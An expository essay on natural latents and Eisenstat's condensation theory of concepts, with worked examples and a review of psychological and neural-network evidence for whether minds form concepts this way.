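A reader objected that a realistic observer would end up with latents at every scale, most of which wouldn't matter to anyone. The reply was that a latent spread over more of the world is more likely to be relevant, unless the observer knows something specific, such as that a particular cat lives next door. The reader answered that a mouse has reason to care about what cats have in common, but for most other purposes the important fact about cats may be their combined effect on wildlife. The reader seems right, because neither mediation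 nor redundancy measures importance, so a variable can qualify as a natural latent without being a useful concept.

Wentworth's answer also leaves the latents unorganized. The natural latents of the oaks and of the pines both contain T, but the conditions don't separate this shared part from the rest.

### A latent for every group of observables

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, describes all the latents together. It allows one latent, Λ(A), for every non-empty set A of observables. Most latents are usually constants, which an observer can ignore. The only requirement is that, for each observable, the latents of all the sets containing it together determine it exactly.

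For the four trees, the obvious choice is Λ(1,2,3,4) = T, Λ(1,2) = O and Λ(3,4) = P, with each tree's own bit attached to that tree alone. Sets can also partly overlap. If trees 1 and 3 grow on the same hillside, a latent for the hillside is attached to {1,3}, which shares only tree 1 with the set of oaks, {1,2}.

The essay *Condensation* explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a separate notebook on differential equations has tags for both. Copying the equations into both subject notebooks would also work, but a clerk would then have to carry them twice when a visitor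 asks about both subjects. The aim is to keep the pile of notebooks as light as possible for every combination of questions.

The notebooks are the latents, and the answers are the observables. Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables" because they can be any quantities someone wants to know about, including concepts that person already has.

The weight of the pile is the conditioned score. For a set B of observables it is

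score(B) = Σ H(Λ(A) | all latents above A)

where the sum runs over every set A that has at least one member in common with B, and the latents "above" A are those attached to larger sets that contain all of A. The conditioning matters because a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always has the one on differential equations as well, so the first can take the second for granted.

The score is at least H(B), the joint entropy of the observables in B. The latents attached to B determine those observables, so the latents' joint entropy is at least H(B). The score is at least the latents' joint entropy, because it doesn't subtract information the latents share beyond what the latents above them explain. If score(B) equals H(B) for every B, the condensation is perfect.

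The table compares four ways of describing the trees, in bits:

| Question | Lowest possible score | Each tree on its own | One latent for everything | T, with the rest in each tree | T, O, P and private bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oak | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Both oaks | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| An oak and a pine | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| All four trees | 7 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Keeping one notebook per question is perfect for single questions, but it repeats shared information with every further question, as the column for "each tree on its own" shows. The arrangement is therefore not the best overall, although a reader of *Condensation* suspected it would be.

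Ordinary compression only has to get the last row right. No description is shorter than storing all seven bits in one block, but that is the worst arrangement for someone who wants to know about one oak. Efficient codes often have to mix things together like this. Suppose the weather each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy with equal probability. Encoding each day separately takes two binary digits per day, or ten for five days. The five days together have only 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, so eight digits are enough to number them all, but finding Wednesday's weather then requires decoding the whole block.

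### When a condensation is perfect

The amount by which a score exceeds its lower bound has two parts. With Λ_B for all the latents attached to at least one member of B,

score(B) − H(B) = [score(B) − H(Λ_B)] + H(Λ_B | B)

The part in square brackets is a KL divergence. It measures how much the latents depend on one another in ways that the latents above them don't explain. The last term is the uncertainty about the latents that remains after seeing the observables in B. Neither part can be negative, so a perfect condensation needs both to be zero for every B.

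This gives Eisenstat's test for a perfect condensation, which has two conditions:

- **Recovery.** Each latent is a function of every single observable it is attached to.
- **Independence.** The latents form a Bayes net in which the parents of Λ(A) are the latents above A.

Recovery is the redundancy condition applied to each latent over its own set. Independence serves the same purpose as mediation. It implies, for example, that everything attached to oak 1 is independent of everything attached to oak 2, given the latents attached to both.

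### Thirty-six points

Clustering shows what happens when recovery fails slightly. Suppose 36 points on a map form four clusters of nine, and the clusters form two groups of two. An observer knows in advance which points belong together but not where they are. Let each group's centre have 256 equally likely positions (8 bits) and each cluster's centre have 64 positions relative to its group (6 bits), spaced far enough apart that any single point reveals both centres. All the clusters have the same shape, which is round, stretched to the left or stretched to the right with equal probability (1.6 bits). Given the shape, each point falls in one of 64 cells around its cluster's centre (6 bits). Half of these cells are in a middle region shared by all three shapes, and the other half are unique to the shape.

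One way to model the points is in sequence, by predicting each from all the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. In terms of condensation, each point is then a latent attached to itself and to every later point. Another way is to draw one large latent and compute the whole map from it, as many image generators do. The third is a hierarchy, with the shape attached to all 36 points, each group's centre to 18 points, each cluster's centre to nine, and each point's cell to that point alone. The scores, in bits, are:

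| Question | Lowest possible score | Sequence | One latent | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 20.8 | 20.8 | 257.6 | 21.6 |
| Last point | 20.8 | 257.6 | 257.6 | 21.6 |
| All of the first cluster | 69.6 | 69.6 | 257.6 | 69.6 |
| The first point in each cluster | 65.5 | 209.6 | 257.6 | 65.6 |
| All 36 points | 257.6 | 257.6 | 257.6 | 257.6 |

All three models make the same predictions about the points and differ only in their scores. The sequence scores perfectly on any question about an opening run of points but poorly on most others. The single latent scores well only on questions about the whole map.

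The hierarchy exceeds the minimum by at most 0.8 bits, and this excess is the remaining uncertainty about the shape. Half the time, a single point falls in the common middle region and gives no information about the shape, so one point leaves an average of 0.79 of the 1.6 bits unresolved. Each additional point halves that average.

A single point from a bell-shaped cluster locates the cluster's centre only roughly, so the scores also include a penalty for the digits of the centre that the point leaves uncertain. The size of this penalty depends on how finely the model records the centre, as it did when Carol rounded the bias of her coin. A hierarchy works well when the clusters are tight compared with the distances between them.

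### When two condensations must agree

Eisenstat calls a latent together with all the latents above it a cone. For the oaks, the cone is (T, O). This is close to the ordinary meaning of "oak", since what people know about oaks includes whatever is true of trees in general. His agreement theorem is that if Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for any set of those observables, Alice's cone and Bob's cone determine each other.

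Alice's and Bob's oak cones determine each other. This follows from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines any redund over the same variables. Alice can recover her oak cone from either oak, so it is a redund over the two oaks. In Bob's model, the oaks are independent given the latents attached to both of them, so his oak cone is a mediator and determines Alice's. The same argument with Alice and Bob swapped shows that her cone determines his.

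For three observables, the argument applies twice. Alice's cone for X1, X2 and X3 can be recovered from any one of them, so Bob's cone for X1 and X2 determines it. Given Bob's cone for all three, his cone for that pair is independent of everything he attaches to X3. Since Alice's cone can also be recovered from X3, Bob's cone for all three determines it. Each extra observable adds one more step.

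The errors carry over as well. For two observables, the uncertainty that Bob's cone leaves about Alice's is at most

I(Bob's latents for X1; Bob's latents for X2 | Bob's cone) + H(Alice's cone | X1) + H(Alice's cone | X2)

As in the theorem for a single latent, only Alice's latents have to be recoverable, and only Bob's have to make the observables independent.

In an imperfect condensation, information can end up attached to a neighbouring set, a problem that doesn't arise with single latents. Suppose Alice attaches O to a hundred oaks, while Bob attaches it to 99 of them and keeps a separate copy with the last one. Bob's cone for the full hundred contains T but not O, so it has no information about what makes Alice's oaks oaks, even though the two condensations are almost identical. Eisenstat's general theorem, which he calls the objectivity theorem, solves this by comparing Alice's cone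 with a somewhat larger family of Bob's latents. If Alice includes everything Bob attaches to at least 99 of the oaks, she finds O. The bound then adds up the recovery errors and the failures of independence for the family she has chosen.

According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective because it suggests a single correct way to represent the world. He prefers to ask what different agents have in common. But the essay points out that his theorems are much like Wentworth's, since they give conditions under which one set of latents is correct apart from relabelling.

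### From condensations to natural latents and back

The two theories can be converted into each other with small errors. Suppose a condensation's score is never more than ε bits above the minimum. For any group of observables, let Λ be all the latents attached to at least two members. Then Λ is a mediator for the group to within ε. It is also recoverable to within ε when any one member is missing, because every latent in Λ is still attached to a remaining member, so Λ satisfies weak redundancy. For the four trees, Λ is (T, O, P), which can be worked out from any three trees.

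Strong redundancy needs a smaller variable. Let Λ' contain only the latents attached to every member of the group, such as T for all four trees. Any single member determines Λ' to within ε, but Λ' may not be a mediator, because it omits latents that only some members share. If the omitted latents carry at most δ bits once Λ' is known, the mediation error for a group of m observables is at most ε + mδ. For the four trees, δ is 2 bits, so the bound is too loose to be useful. For a group of oaks that share no finer latents, δ is zero.

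A strong natural latent therefore exists where the hierarchy has no further levels inside the group. A group of two observables can't have further levels, because any latent attached to two of its members is attached to the whole group. This is one reason dividing the data into two blocks works so well for natural latents.

In the other direction, suppose Λ is a natural latent with a mediation error and redundancy errors of at most ε. Attach Λ to all the observables, attach each observable's own value to that observable alone, and leave every other latent empty. The score for a set B is then

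H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi | Λ), summed over the observables in B

By mediation, the sum is at most H(B | Λ) + ε, so the score is at most H(Λ, B) + ε. By redundancy, H(Λ, B) is at most H(B) + ε. The score is therefore within 2ε of its minimum, with each condition contributing ε.

With this construction, the agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations. No latent lies above Λ, so its cone contains only Λ itself, and Alice's Λ and Bob's Λ determine each other.

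### What condensation gives up

A condensation guarantees agreement about cones but not about the individual latents, so the pieces of a hierarchy are less objective than the wholes they belong to. In the tree example, Bob could replace O with a bit O' that records whether O and T match. His condensation would still be perfect, because anyone who has T can work out O from O'. But O' alone gives no information about O. If Alice asks Bob what distinguishes oaks from other trees and he passes on only O', she learns nothing until he adds T.

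Some data have no good condensation. One example is two fair coin tosses, X1 and X2, and a third variable, X3, that records whether they match. No two of these variables share any information, so recovery makes every shared latent constant, and no shared latent can explain the dependence among the three. Attaching each observable to itself uses 1 bit more than necessary for the question about all three. Attaching X1 to the set {1,3} and X2 to the set {2,3} removes that excess, but then X3 alone takes 2 bits instead of 1. *Condensation* traces the problem to synergy, which is information that observables carry jointly but none carries alone.

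Requiring each latent to be recoverable from a single observable is also very strict. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, which limits the number of latents and requires each to be recoverable from any sufficiently large part of its set. In his example, the latents are the biases of a collection of dice, and each observation is the sum of two dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but a die's bias can be recovered from enough sums that include it. The sets of sums for different dice overlap without being nested, so this is an example of overlapping concepts, though Eisenstat would like less artificial ones.

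If two almost perfect condensations are well separated, meaning that the sets of any two shared latents differ by enough observables, then Alice's latents should match Bob's one to one. Without separation, each of Alice's latents corresponds to a small number of Bob's. Low scores imply the recovery and independence parts of the new standard, but the converse needs a stronger form of recovery.

Separation fails when structure exists at every scale. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 random steps, each one metre forward or back. Alice makes the walker's position at step 500 her top latent, since it makes the two halves of the walk independent, and then divides each half in the same way. Bob starts at step 480 instead. His top latent works just as well, but knowing it leaves Alice's uncertain by about 4.5 metres. If his lower levels include the positions at steps 495 and 505, knowing both reduces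 the uncertainty to about 1.6 metres. Bob can therefore only approximate Alice's concept by combining several of his own. Eisenstat raises the same problem for a picture of a tree and its branches, where a single branch is large enough to affect the tree's overall shape. It is an open question whether a closer correspondence than this can be proved.

Condensation provides a standard for judging latents, but not a way to find them. With 36 points, there are about 69 billion sets that could have a latent. Each latent's set is also fixed, so the theory assumes that the observer either already knows which points belong together or treats membership as something else to explain.

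*Condensation* questions two features of the information desk. The clerks can do unlimited computation without penalty, and the rule that they must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by its results. If an instruction book specified exactly what to fetch for each combination of questions, and storage weren't penalized, the best policy would be to store a separate compressed answer for every combination, and shared concepts would have no purpose. The essay suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval, which would make it worthwhile to reuse material. People have limited memory and attention, so this seems a better starting point for a theory of human concepts, but nobody has yet proved an agreement theorem for it.

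### Concepts without probabilities

In one version of condensation, the latents are strings of binary digits, as in the story of the customer and the bartender. This version doesn't need a shared probability distribution, but it handles small observations badly. However biased a coin is, recording one toss takes a whole digit, so a notebook about the bias saves no digits. The bias becomes a useful latent only if each observable is a long batch of tosses.

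Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from strings and puts more weight on how concepts change. Astronomers once had separate concepts for the morning star and the evening star, then merged them into Venus, and they later moved the boundary of "planet" to exclude Pluto. Hu represents an agent's whole experience as one string and its concepts as further strings. These must form what he calls a determination, in which a short program can recover any one of the strings from all the others. Three bits, where the third records whether the first two match, are the simplest case. For an experience I and two concepts A and B, the requirement is

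K(I | A, B) ≈ 0, K(A | I, B) ≈ 0 and K(B | I, A) ≈ 0

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the approximation ignores terms that grow only logarithmically.

This keeps concepts tied to experience but allows far too many of them. Hu therefore measures the excess information of a division, which is the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately rather than the whole. If a division puts the same fact into both A and B, the bits for that fact are counted twice, as with the duplicated notes on differential equations.

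Excess information alone can't pick out concepts, because putting all of I into A and nothing into B leaves no excess. The account therefore relies largely on competition between concepts. When new experience arrives, the existing concept that can describe it in the fewest additional bits absorbs it. Concepts grow, shrink, split and merge as this continues. To share a concept, one agent sends another a small seed, such as two or three examples of an avocado, and the receiver uses the same procedure to rebuild the concept from its own experience.

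The seeds offer an explanation of how a toddler can learn a word from so few examples, but it assumes that both agents follow the same procedure. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, by contrast, Bob may use any mediator. Hu also relies on K, which no program can compute, so anyone applying the method has to substitute a practical compressor's output. Two agents with different compressors may then assign the same piece of experience to different concepts.

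## Do people and trained networks form concepts this way?

The theorems hold whether or not anyone's concepts are natural latents, so the natural abstraction hypothesis needs evidence from actual minds. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth applies the hypothesis to most human concepts and many kinds of mind.

This and the two conditions give predictions that researchers can check. If "bird" is a mediator, one feature should barely help predict another among birds. If "bird" is also a redund, a small part of the evidence, such as a feather or a few notes of song, should be enough to identify a bird. Learners who make the same predictions about the world should also have categories that determine each other. But learners can agree for many other reasons, so agreement alone is weak evidence.

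Recoverability alone is weak evidence too. Psychologists measure something close to it, called cue validity, which is the probability of a category given a feature. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues (1976) described categories as a compromise between predicting as many properties as possible from any one property, which favours many fine categories, and ignoring differences that don't matter. Cue validity isn't enough to find this compromise, because a broader category always scores at least as high as a narrower one within it. Every bird is an animal, for example, so wings make "animal" at least as probable as "bird". Redundancy has the same bias, since a constant satisfies it perfectly. Mediation favours narrower categories, because wings, feathers and beaks are still correlated once we know that something is an animal.

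### Anderson's model

The best-known psychological model that assumes mediation is the rational model of categorisation, which John Anderson published in 1991. It is "rational" in that it derives behaviour from what would be optimal for predicting an object's unseen features. Anderson assumed that objects fall into separate categories and that features are independent within each category. According to *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026), he also assumed that people keep only one hypothesis about which objects belong together.

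A learner in this model places each object as it arrives. If she has already seen n objects, and a category has k members, the prior probability that the next object belongs to it is

ck / ((1 − c) + cn)

where c is the chance that any two objects belong together. The probability of a new category is (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn). She then multiplies each prior by the probabilities of the object's features, one at a time, which is legitimate only if the features are independent within the category.

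Suppose c is 0.5 and she has put four animals in one category, all with fur, four legs and a tail. Before she sees the next animal's features, the probability that it belongs to that category is 0.8. She estimates that a member of the category has each feature with probability 5/6, and uses 1/2 for a new category. If the animal has fur and four legs but no tail, its features have probability 5/6 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.116 in the old category and 0.125 in a new one. The old category's higher prior outweighs this small difference, so the animal joins it with probability 0.79. If the animal has fur but neither four legs nor a tail, a new category is slightly more likely, with probability 0.57.

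Anderson reported that the model accounts for many laboratory findings. People's judgments are influenced by a category's central tendency and by particular examples, and people pick out "basic-level" categories such as "dog", which lies between "animal" and "poodle". These findings support the model as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence for its assumption that features are independent within categories. The model also doesn't require a single feature to be enough to identify the category.

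### Rats, mice and two hormones

The first direct tests did not support this idea. In the usual experiment, people saw coloured shapes sorted into about four groups and had to guess the colour of a new item from its shape. Some studies found that people relied only on the most likely group, while others found that they ignored the groups. In four experiments, *Noncategorical approaches to feature prediction with uncertain categories* (2010) found that people mostly looked at which features went together across all the items, even when the experimenters made the groups more noticeable.

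*Predictions with Uncertain Categorization* (Konovalova and Le Mens, 2016) identifies a problem with this design. Suppose one person ignores the groups and works out what proportion of all the squares are red. Another averages the proportions of red squares in each group, weighting each by the chance that a square comes from that group. By the law of total probability, both get the same answer, so you can't tell from their guesses who used the groups.

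Continuous measurements avoid the problem. Konovalova and Le Mens told participants to imagine they were biochemists studying two invented hormones, Rexin and Protropin, in blood samples from rats and mice. Rexin averaged 80 in rats and 50 in mice, with a standard deviation of 10. Protropin averaged 60 in rats and 70 in mice, with a standard deviation of 5. The hormones were independent within each species. Participants studied scatter plots of both species, then predicted Protropin from Rexin for 48 samples whose labels had been lost.

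A sample with a Rexin level of 60 has a 0.82 probability of coming from a mouse, so Anderson's model predicts an average Protropin level of 68.2. Someone who considers only the more likely species would predict 70, while someone who ignores species and draws a straight line through all the samples would predict about 66.2.

Anderson's model gave the best fit for 64% of the 28 participants, and the other two strategies for 18% each. Konovalova and Le Mens then added models that allow the hormones to be correlated within a species. The share best fitted by Anderson's original model fell to 36%, and a version of his model with correlation fitted 46% best. Almost half the participants behaved as if there were a correlation where none existed. Konovalova and Le Mens suggest that people find it hard to accept that there is no pattern, or that they don't expect an experimenter to show them a graph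 without one.

In a second experiment, the hormones had a correlation of 0.7 within each species. Anderson's original model was the best fit for only one of the 82 participants. The version with correlation was the best fit for 63% to 72% of participants, depending on whether and how the experimenters first asked which species the sample came from.

Konovalova and Le Mens don't calculate the two errors in human judgements, but these results allow a rough estimate of them. The table compares the blood samples with the average parameters of the correlated model fitted to the participants.

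| | Samples, first experiment | Judgements, first experiment | Samples, second experiment | Judgements, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a species | 0 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mediation error of species, in bits | 0 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty about species given Rexin, in bits | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

In the second experiment, people retained much, but not all, of the dependence that the species left unexplained. They also switched from one species to the other more sharply than the data justified, as if they could identify the animal from Rexin almost without error. This second result, in the last row, is less certain than the first because the sharpness of the switch may reflect how people make decisions as well as what they believe. Averaging over participants also hides differences between them.

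Konovalova and Le Mens (2018), in *Feature inference with uncertain categorization*, followed up with four experiments of the new kind and one of an older kind, all with independent features. Anderson's model predicted people's answers better than its competitors did. The researchers argue that the earlier failures came from tasks that violated the model's independence assumption. The Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* reports that when the species was in doubt, people gave the typical level for a rat or the typical level for a mouse, and almost nothing in between. How often they chose each depended on the probabilities, so they took both species into account without averaging the two levels.

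There is decent evidence that people can use a mediator when they have one, and that they notice when a category isn't a mediator. This evidence has little bearing on how categories form, because the experimenters supplied the categories "rat" and "mouse".

### Correlations inside natural categories

Natural categories resemble the second experiment more than the first. In 1984 the psychologists Barbara Malt and Edward Smith reported that properties tend to stay correlated within everyday categories. Small birds, for example, are more likely to sing than large ones, which would mean that "bird" is not an exact mediator.

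The standard defence is that the correlation belongs to subcategories. Chin-Parker and Ross give the example of bicycles, whose tyres and handlebars are correlated within the category "bicycle". That correlation becomes a difference between categories when bicycles are divided by type. Suppose half of all bicycles are road bikes and half are mountain bikes, and that tyres and handlebars each match the type 90% of the time, independently. Then tyres and handlebars have the same joint distribution as the two noisy copies. They share 0.32 bits of information among bicycles in general and none once the type is known.

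This defence can explain too much, because Suppes and Zanotti's theorem guarantees that some hidden variable will remove any given correlation. That raises the question of what would count against a proposed subcategory. A subcategory deserves belief if the evidence for it is redundant, so that features other than the correlated pair also reveal it. The type of bicycle is hard to recover from tyres and handlebars alone, and a constant has lower total error than the type does. But if a bicycle has eighteen parts that each match its type 90% of the time, either half of them identifies the type almost perfectly.

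The defence does not work for smooth correlations. If size and pitch of song vary continuously among birds, with a bell-shaped joint distribution, no finite number of subcategories removes the correlation completely. A continuous hidden variable can, but it may be a poor concept. For two measurements with a correlation of 0.7, like the hormones within one species, any variable that removes the correlation exactly has redundancy errors totalling at least log2(1.7) = 0.77 bits, even by the lenient stochastic definition. It would explain only 0.49 bits of shared information, so by the account's own standard it is better to leave the correlation in place.

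Whether people learn such correlations depends on the learning task. Chin-Parker and Ross had one group learn categories by classifying examples and another by inferring a missing feature of an example whose category they knew. They tested both groups on classification, prediction, typicality and production. Only the inference group was sensitive to correlations within the category, and some tests showed this more clearly than others. This result is hard to explain if the data alone determine the concept, since both groups learned the same categories. It fits better with a theory that includes what the learner needs to predict, as the information bottleneck does.

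### Colour words

A 2018 study of colour naming by Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby tested the bottleneck on human categories. They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages named 330 coloured chips, and added data for English. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind, with some perceptual blur, and a listener tries to reconstruct it from the word. A larger vocabulary conveys the colour more accurately but keeps more information about it. The researchers fitted one number per language, the trade-off parameter β, and found that the languages came close to the best possible accuracy for the amount of information their words carry. The values of β were only slightly above 1.

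This result suggests that the strong guarantee for natural latents doesn't hold for colour, though people sometimes treat it as support for any account of concepts as compressed information. If colours had an exact natural latent, the bottleneck would produce the same categories at every β above 1, and all these languages would divide up the colours identically. Instead, some languages have three or four basic colour terms, English has eleven, and the best system changes with β. Speakers with different vocabularies can all be efficient without having equivalent concepts.

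The result also depends on the model's assumptions about perception and about how often people need to mention each colour. That frequency is hard to observe, and Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated it from the naming data. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues reported in 2021 that neural networks trained to communicate about colours also develop nearly efficient naming systems. This makes the trade-off seem less specific to people, but it doesn't test whether a colour word makes anything independent.

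### Networks that resemble each other

Claims about trained networks mostly concern the third prediction, agreement. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". For one of their measures, they used a set of captioned pictures and compared two networks, for example a vision model given the pictures and a language model given the captions. They found each item's nearest neighbours among each network's internal states, then calculated the fraction of neighbours that matched. This score rose as the language models improved, but the best was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that showed weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

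*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) reviews three explanations for such convergence. Training may favour simple solutions. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so two of them are more likely to share one. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than a single task. Any of these could make two networks alike even if their shared representation met neither of the natural latent conditions.

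Two networks can have similar representations that aren't natural latents, or equivalent natural latents that they represent differently. If both memorise the first noisy copy, X1, their representations are identical, but X1 can't be recovered from X2, so it isn't a natural latent. Now suppose two independent bits, B and C, can both be read from any single observable. One network stores B and C, and another stores B and whether B and C match. Each network's state determines the other's, so the two are equivalent as natural latents. But no linear formula gives C from the second network's two values, so researchers who compare networks by fitting linear maps would conclude that C was missing.

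Other research compares networks with brains. Networks trained to recognise objects predict a good part of the activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. Starting from this finding, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that brains and networks differ so much in materials, energy budgets and methods of learning that something more general must be selecting the same solutions. They propose that it is compression in a changing environment, which favours systems that rely on stable relationships. A system that relies on a correlation which holds only in some settings has to encode an exception whenever the setting changes, and these exceptions take up more and more information.

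Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that brains and networks might resemble each other simply because they see similar images, perform similar tasks and, in the case of convolutional networks, have partly similar architectures. To test this, they propose holding the data and architecture fixed while varying the changes of setting that a network meets in training. If the rival explanation is right, a network's accuracy on ordinary images should account for most of its resemblance to the brain. If theirs is right, the resemblance should depend more on how well the changes in training match those an animal encounters.

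The rival explanation seems the safer default until someone runs that test. Even a favourable result would not establish mediation, because Dittrich and Kinne look for a representation that predicts a target in the same way in every setting, and such a representation need not make the parts of the input independent.

### Machines that make nearly the same predictions

Cifuentes comes closest in this literature to a theorem about convergence. The paper models a mind's picture of the world as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that receives an action, produces an output and moves to another state. One example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the user chooses "continue", and keeps its place in the sequence when the user chooses "stay". This machine needs only two states. A four-state machine can behave the same way, but merging its states in pairs gives the two-state one. Cifuentes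 asks whether all machines with the same behaviour, or nearly the same, reduce to a common smallest machine in this way.

If the machines can be of any kind, some behaviours have no common smallest machine, as earlier work had shown. Cifuentes proves that tolerating errors doesn't help. The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that two machines give to any one-step event, so it runs from 0 to 1. For at least one simple behaviour, there is no common smallest machine even if any error below 1 is allowed. The noisy copies are a similar case, where S and X1 both account for the data and neither contains the other.

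Two restrictions restore convergence. The first is linearity. In a linear transducer, the states are vectors, each step applies a linear map, and the weights can be negative, unlike probabilities. If a behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, its smallest linear transducer is unique up to a change of coordinates. Cifuentes shows that if a second behaviour differs from the first by at most ε, and ε is small enough, its smallest linear transducer maps onto the first behaviour's smallest transducer with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends only on the first behaviour. Larger transducers can also be mapped in many cases, but no single bound covers them all.

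The other restriction is that a machine's state must contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs provide. The smallest such "predictive" machine uses causal states, the minimal sufficient statistics of the past for the future. With ordinary measures of distance, similar behaviours need not have similar smallest predictive machines. For any n, Cifuentes constructs two behaviours that differ by only 2^−n but whose smallest predictive machines differ by at least 1/2. This happens because the two machines behave very differently after a rare history, as in the example of Alice and Bob's channel.

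To rule this out, Cifuentes compares the behaviours after every possible history, however improbable. If the behaviours never differ by more than ε, and ε is less than half the distance between the two most similar causal states, one smallest machine maps onto the other with an error of at most ε. For example, suppose a process with three symbols repeats the last symbol half the time and otherwise switches to one of the other two at random. Its most similar causal states are 1/6 apart. Another process that differs only in the probabilities of the first symbol has a matching machine as long as the difference is below 1/12.

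This is progress on a case that Wentworth and Lorell's agreement theorem leaves open, where learners' predictions differ slightly. But the condition is hard to satisfy, because the strict measure gives strange sentences as much weight as common ones. Two networks trained on different collections of text may make very similar predictions after common sentences but very different ones after strange sentences.

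The theorems apply to networks only if networks contain such machines. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive states inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but knows of none that found linear transducers. The paper proposes training models on data from a known linear transducer, then checking whether the trained models contain that transducer.

### Have the two conditions been measured?

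A predictive state inside a network would meet only part of the definition of a natural latent. Redundancy also requires that an observer could recover the state from future observations, which isn't possible with the row of miscopying instruments. A researcher who finds a predictive state would therefore still have to measure whether it can be recovered this way.

No published experiment appears to report both the mediation error and the redundancy error, in bits, for a concept inside a large trained network. Wentworth's trial with image generators was heuristic, and his work with Lorell on irises measured redundancy but assumed mediation. For people, the hormone experiments come closest to testing both conditions, but the experimenters chose the categories. The colour study measured efficiency, and the comparisons between networks and brains measured similarity. Supporters can reasonably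 call these results suggestive, but they would have been the same even if the categories or internal states had failed the mediation and redundancy conditions.

The gap is partly practical. Dittrich and Kinne deliberately avoid estimating mutual information between high-dimensional quantities, and both errors are mutual informations of this kind when the observables are images or passages of text. A researcher would have to reduce each observable to a few values, which could discard the dependence that the concept is supposed to explain.

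## Which concepts does the account leave unexplained?

A researcher who reduces an image to a few values has already chosen the observables, and the theorems apply only after that choice. Wentworth and Lorell call it a crucial assumption that Alice and Bob split the data into X1 and X2 in the same way.

### One set of data, three concepts

Suppose an observer visits a north field and a south field, each on Monday and again on Tuesday. Each visit gives one reading, which records the field's soil (clay or sand) and the day's weather (wet or dry). The two soils and the two days' weather are four independent fair bits. She can sort her four readings into two equal observables in three ways:

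| Division | Exact natural latent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| North field against south field | The weather on both days | 2 |
| Monday against Tuesday | The soil of both fields | 2 |
| North on Monday and south on Tuesday, against the other two | All the data | 4 |

If Alice divides the readings by field and Bob divides them by day, Alice's perfect natural latent is the weather and Bob's is the soil. The weather and the soil share no information, so neither person can work out anything about the other's latent from their own. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because Bob's latent isn't a mediator for Alice's division. Even given the soil, the two fields' readings still depend on the same weather.

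One good reply is that the observer doesn't have to choose between soil and weather. In a condensation, the observer keeps the four readings separate, attaches each field's soil to the two readings from that field, and attaches each day's weather to the two readings from that day. This condensation is perfect and contains both concepts, but someone still has to supply the four readings as the basic units.

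Another reply is that in physical systems most sensible divisions give the same answer, since any two well-separated chunks of a gas reveal the same temperature, but the division can matter even there. Two gases on either side of a movable piston settle at the same pressure but may keep different temperatures. Chunks on opposite sides then share only the pressure, while chunks on the same side also share a temperature. An observer would want to know both facts, so the account isn't defective because different divisions reveal different things. But the theorems work equally well for any division, so they can't explain why minds begin with fields and days and never with the third row of the table.

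### Different senses and different goals

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asked Wentworth whether pressure seems natural only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule might have no use for pressure. Wentworth answered that pressure, volume and temperature would still summarise the evidence for that person, since collisions soon make every other detail of an ordinary measurement useless.

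Soto objected that pressure gives almost no information about where the molecule is either. Wentworth replied that observers' senses provide some distinctions, and observers can only choose which of these to discard. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses and perhaps her goals, and Wentworth agreed.

Alfred Harwood goes further in *Abstractions are not Natural*, arguing that when two minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. They need similar senses, surroundings and goals, and similar limits on memory and computation. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue".

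Harwood's example for goals is a game on a 6 × 6 grid of pixels, which starts in a random pattern of black and white. A program moves a cursor around the grid and flips pixels. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4 × 4 square. Both have to use short programs, so neither can store a separate instruction for every pixel. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle", although both work on the same grid.

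If the 36 starting pixels are independent, their natural latent is a constant, so the account predicts no concepts. But A can't play well with a short program unless it treats the top half differently from the bottom half. "Top half" is useful for acting on the grid even though it doesn't explain any correlation.

The concept does explain correlations for someone who watches the players. Suppose an onlooker sees many finished grids, half by A and half by B. The two patterns differ at 18 pixels, and the onlooker can tell who played from any one of them. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over those 18 pixels. To know what that identity implies, the onlooker has to learn about halves, rims and middles. A reader made a similar point about a shared board, where each system would have to learn the other's regions to predict its moves.

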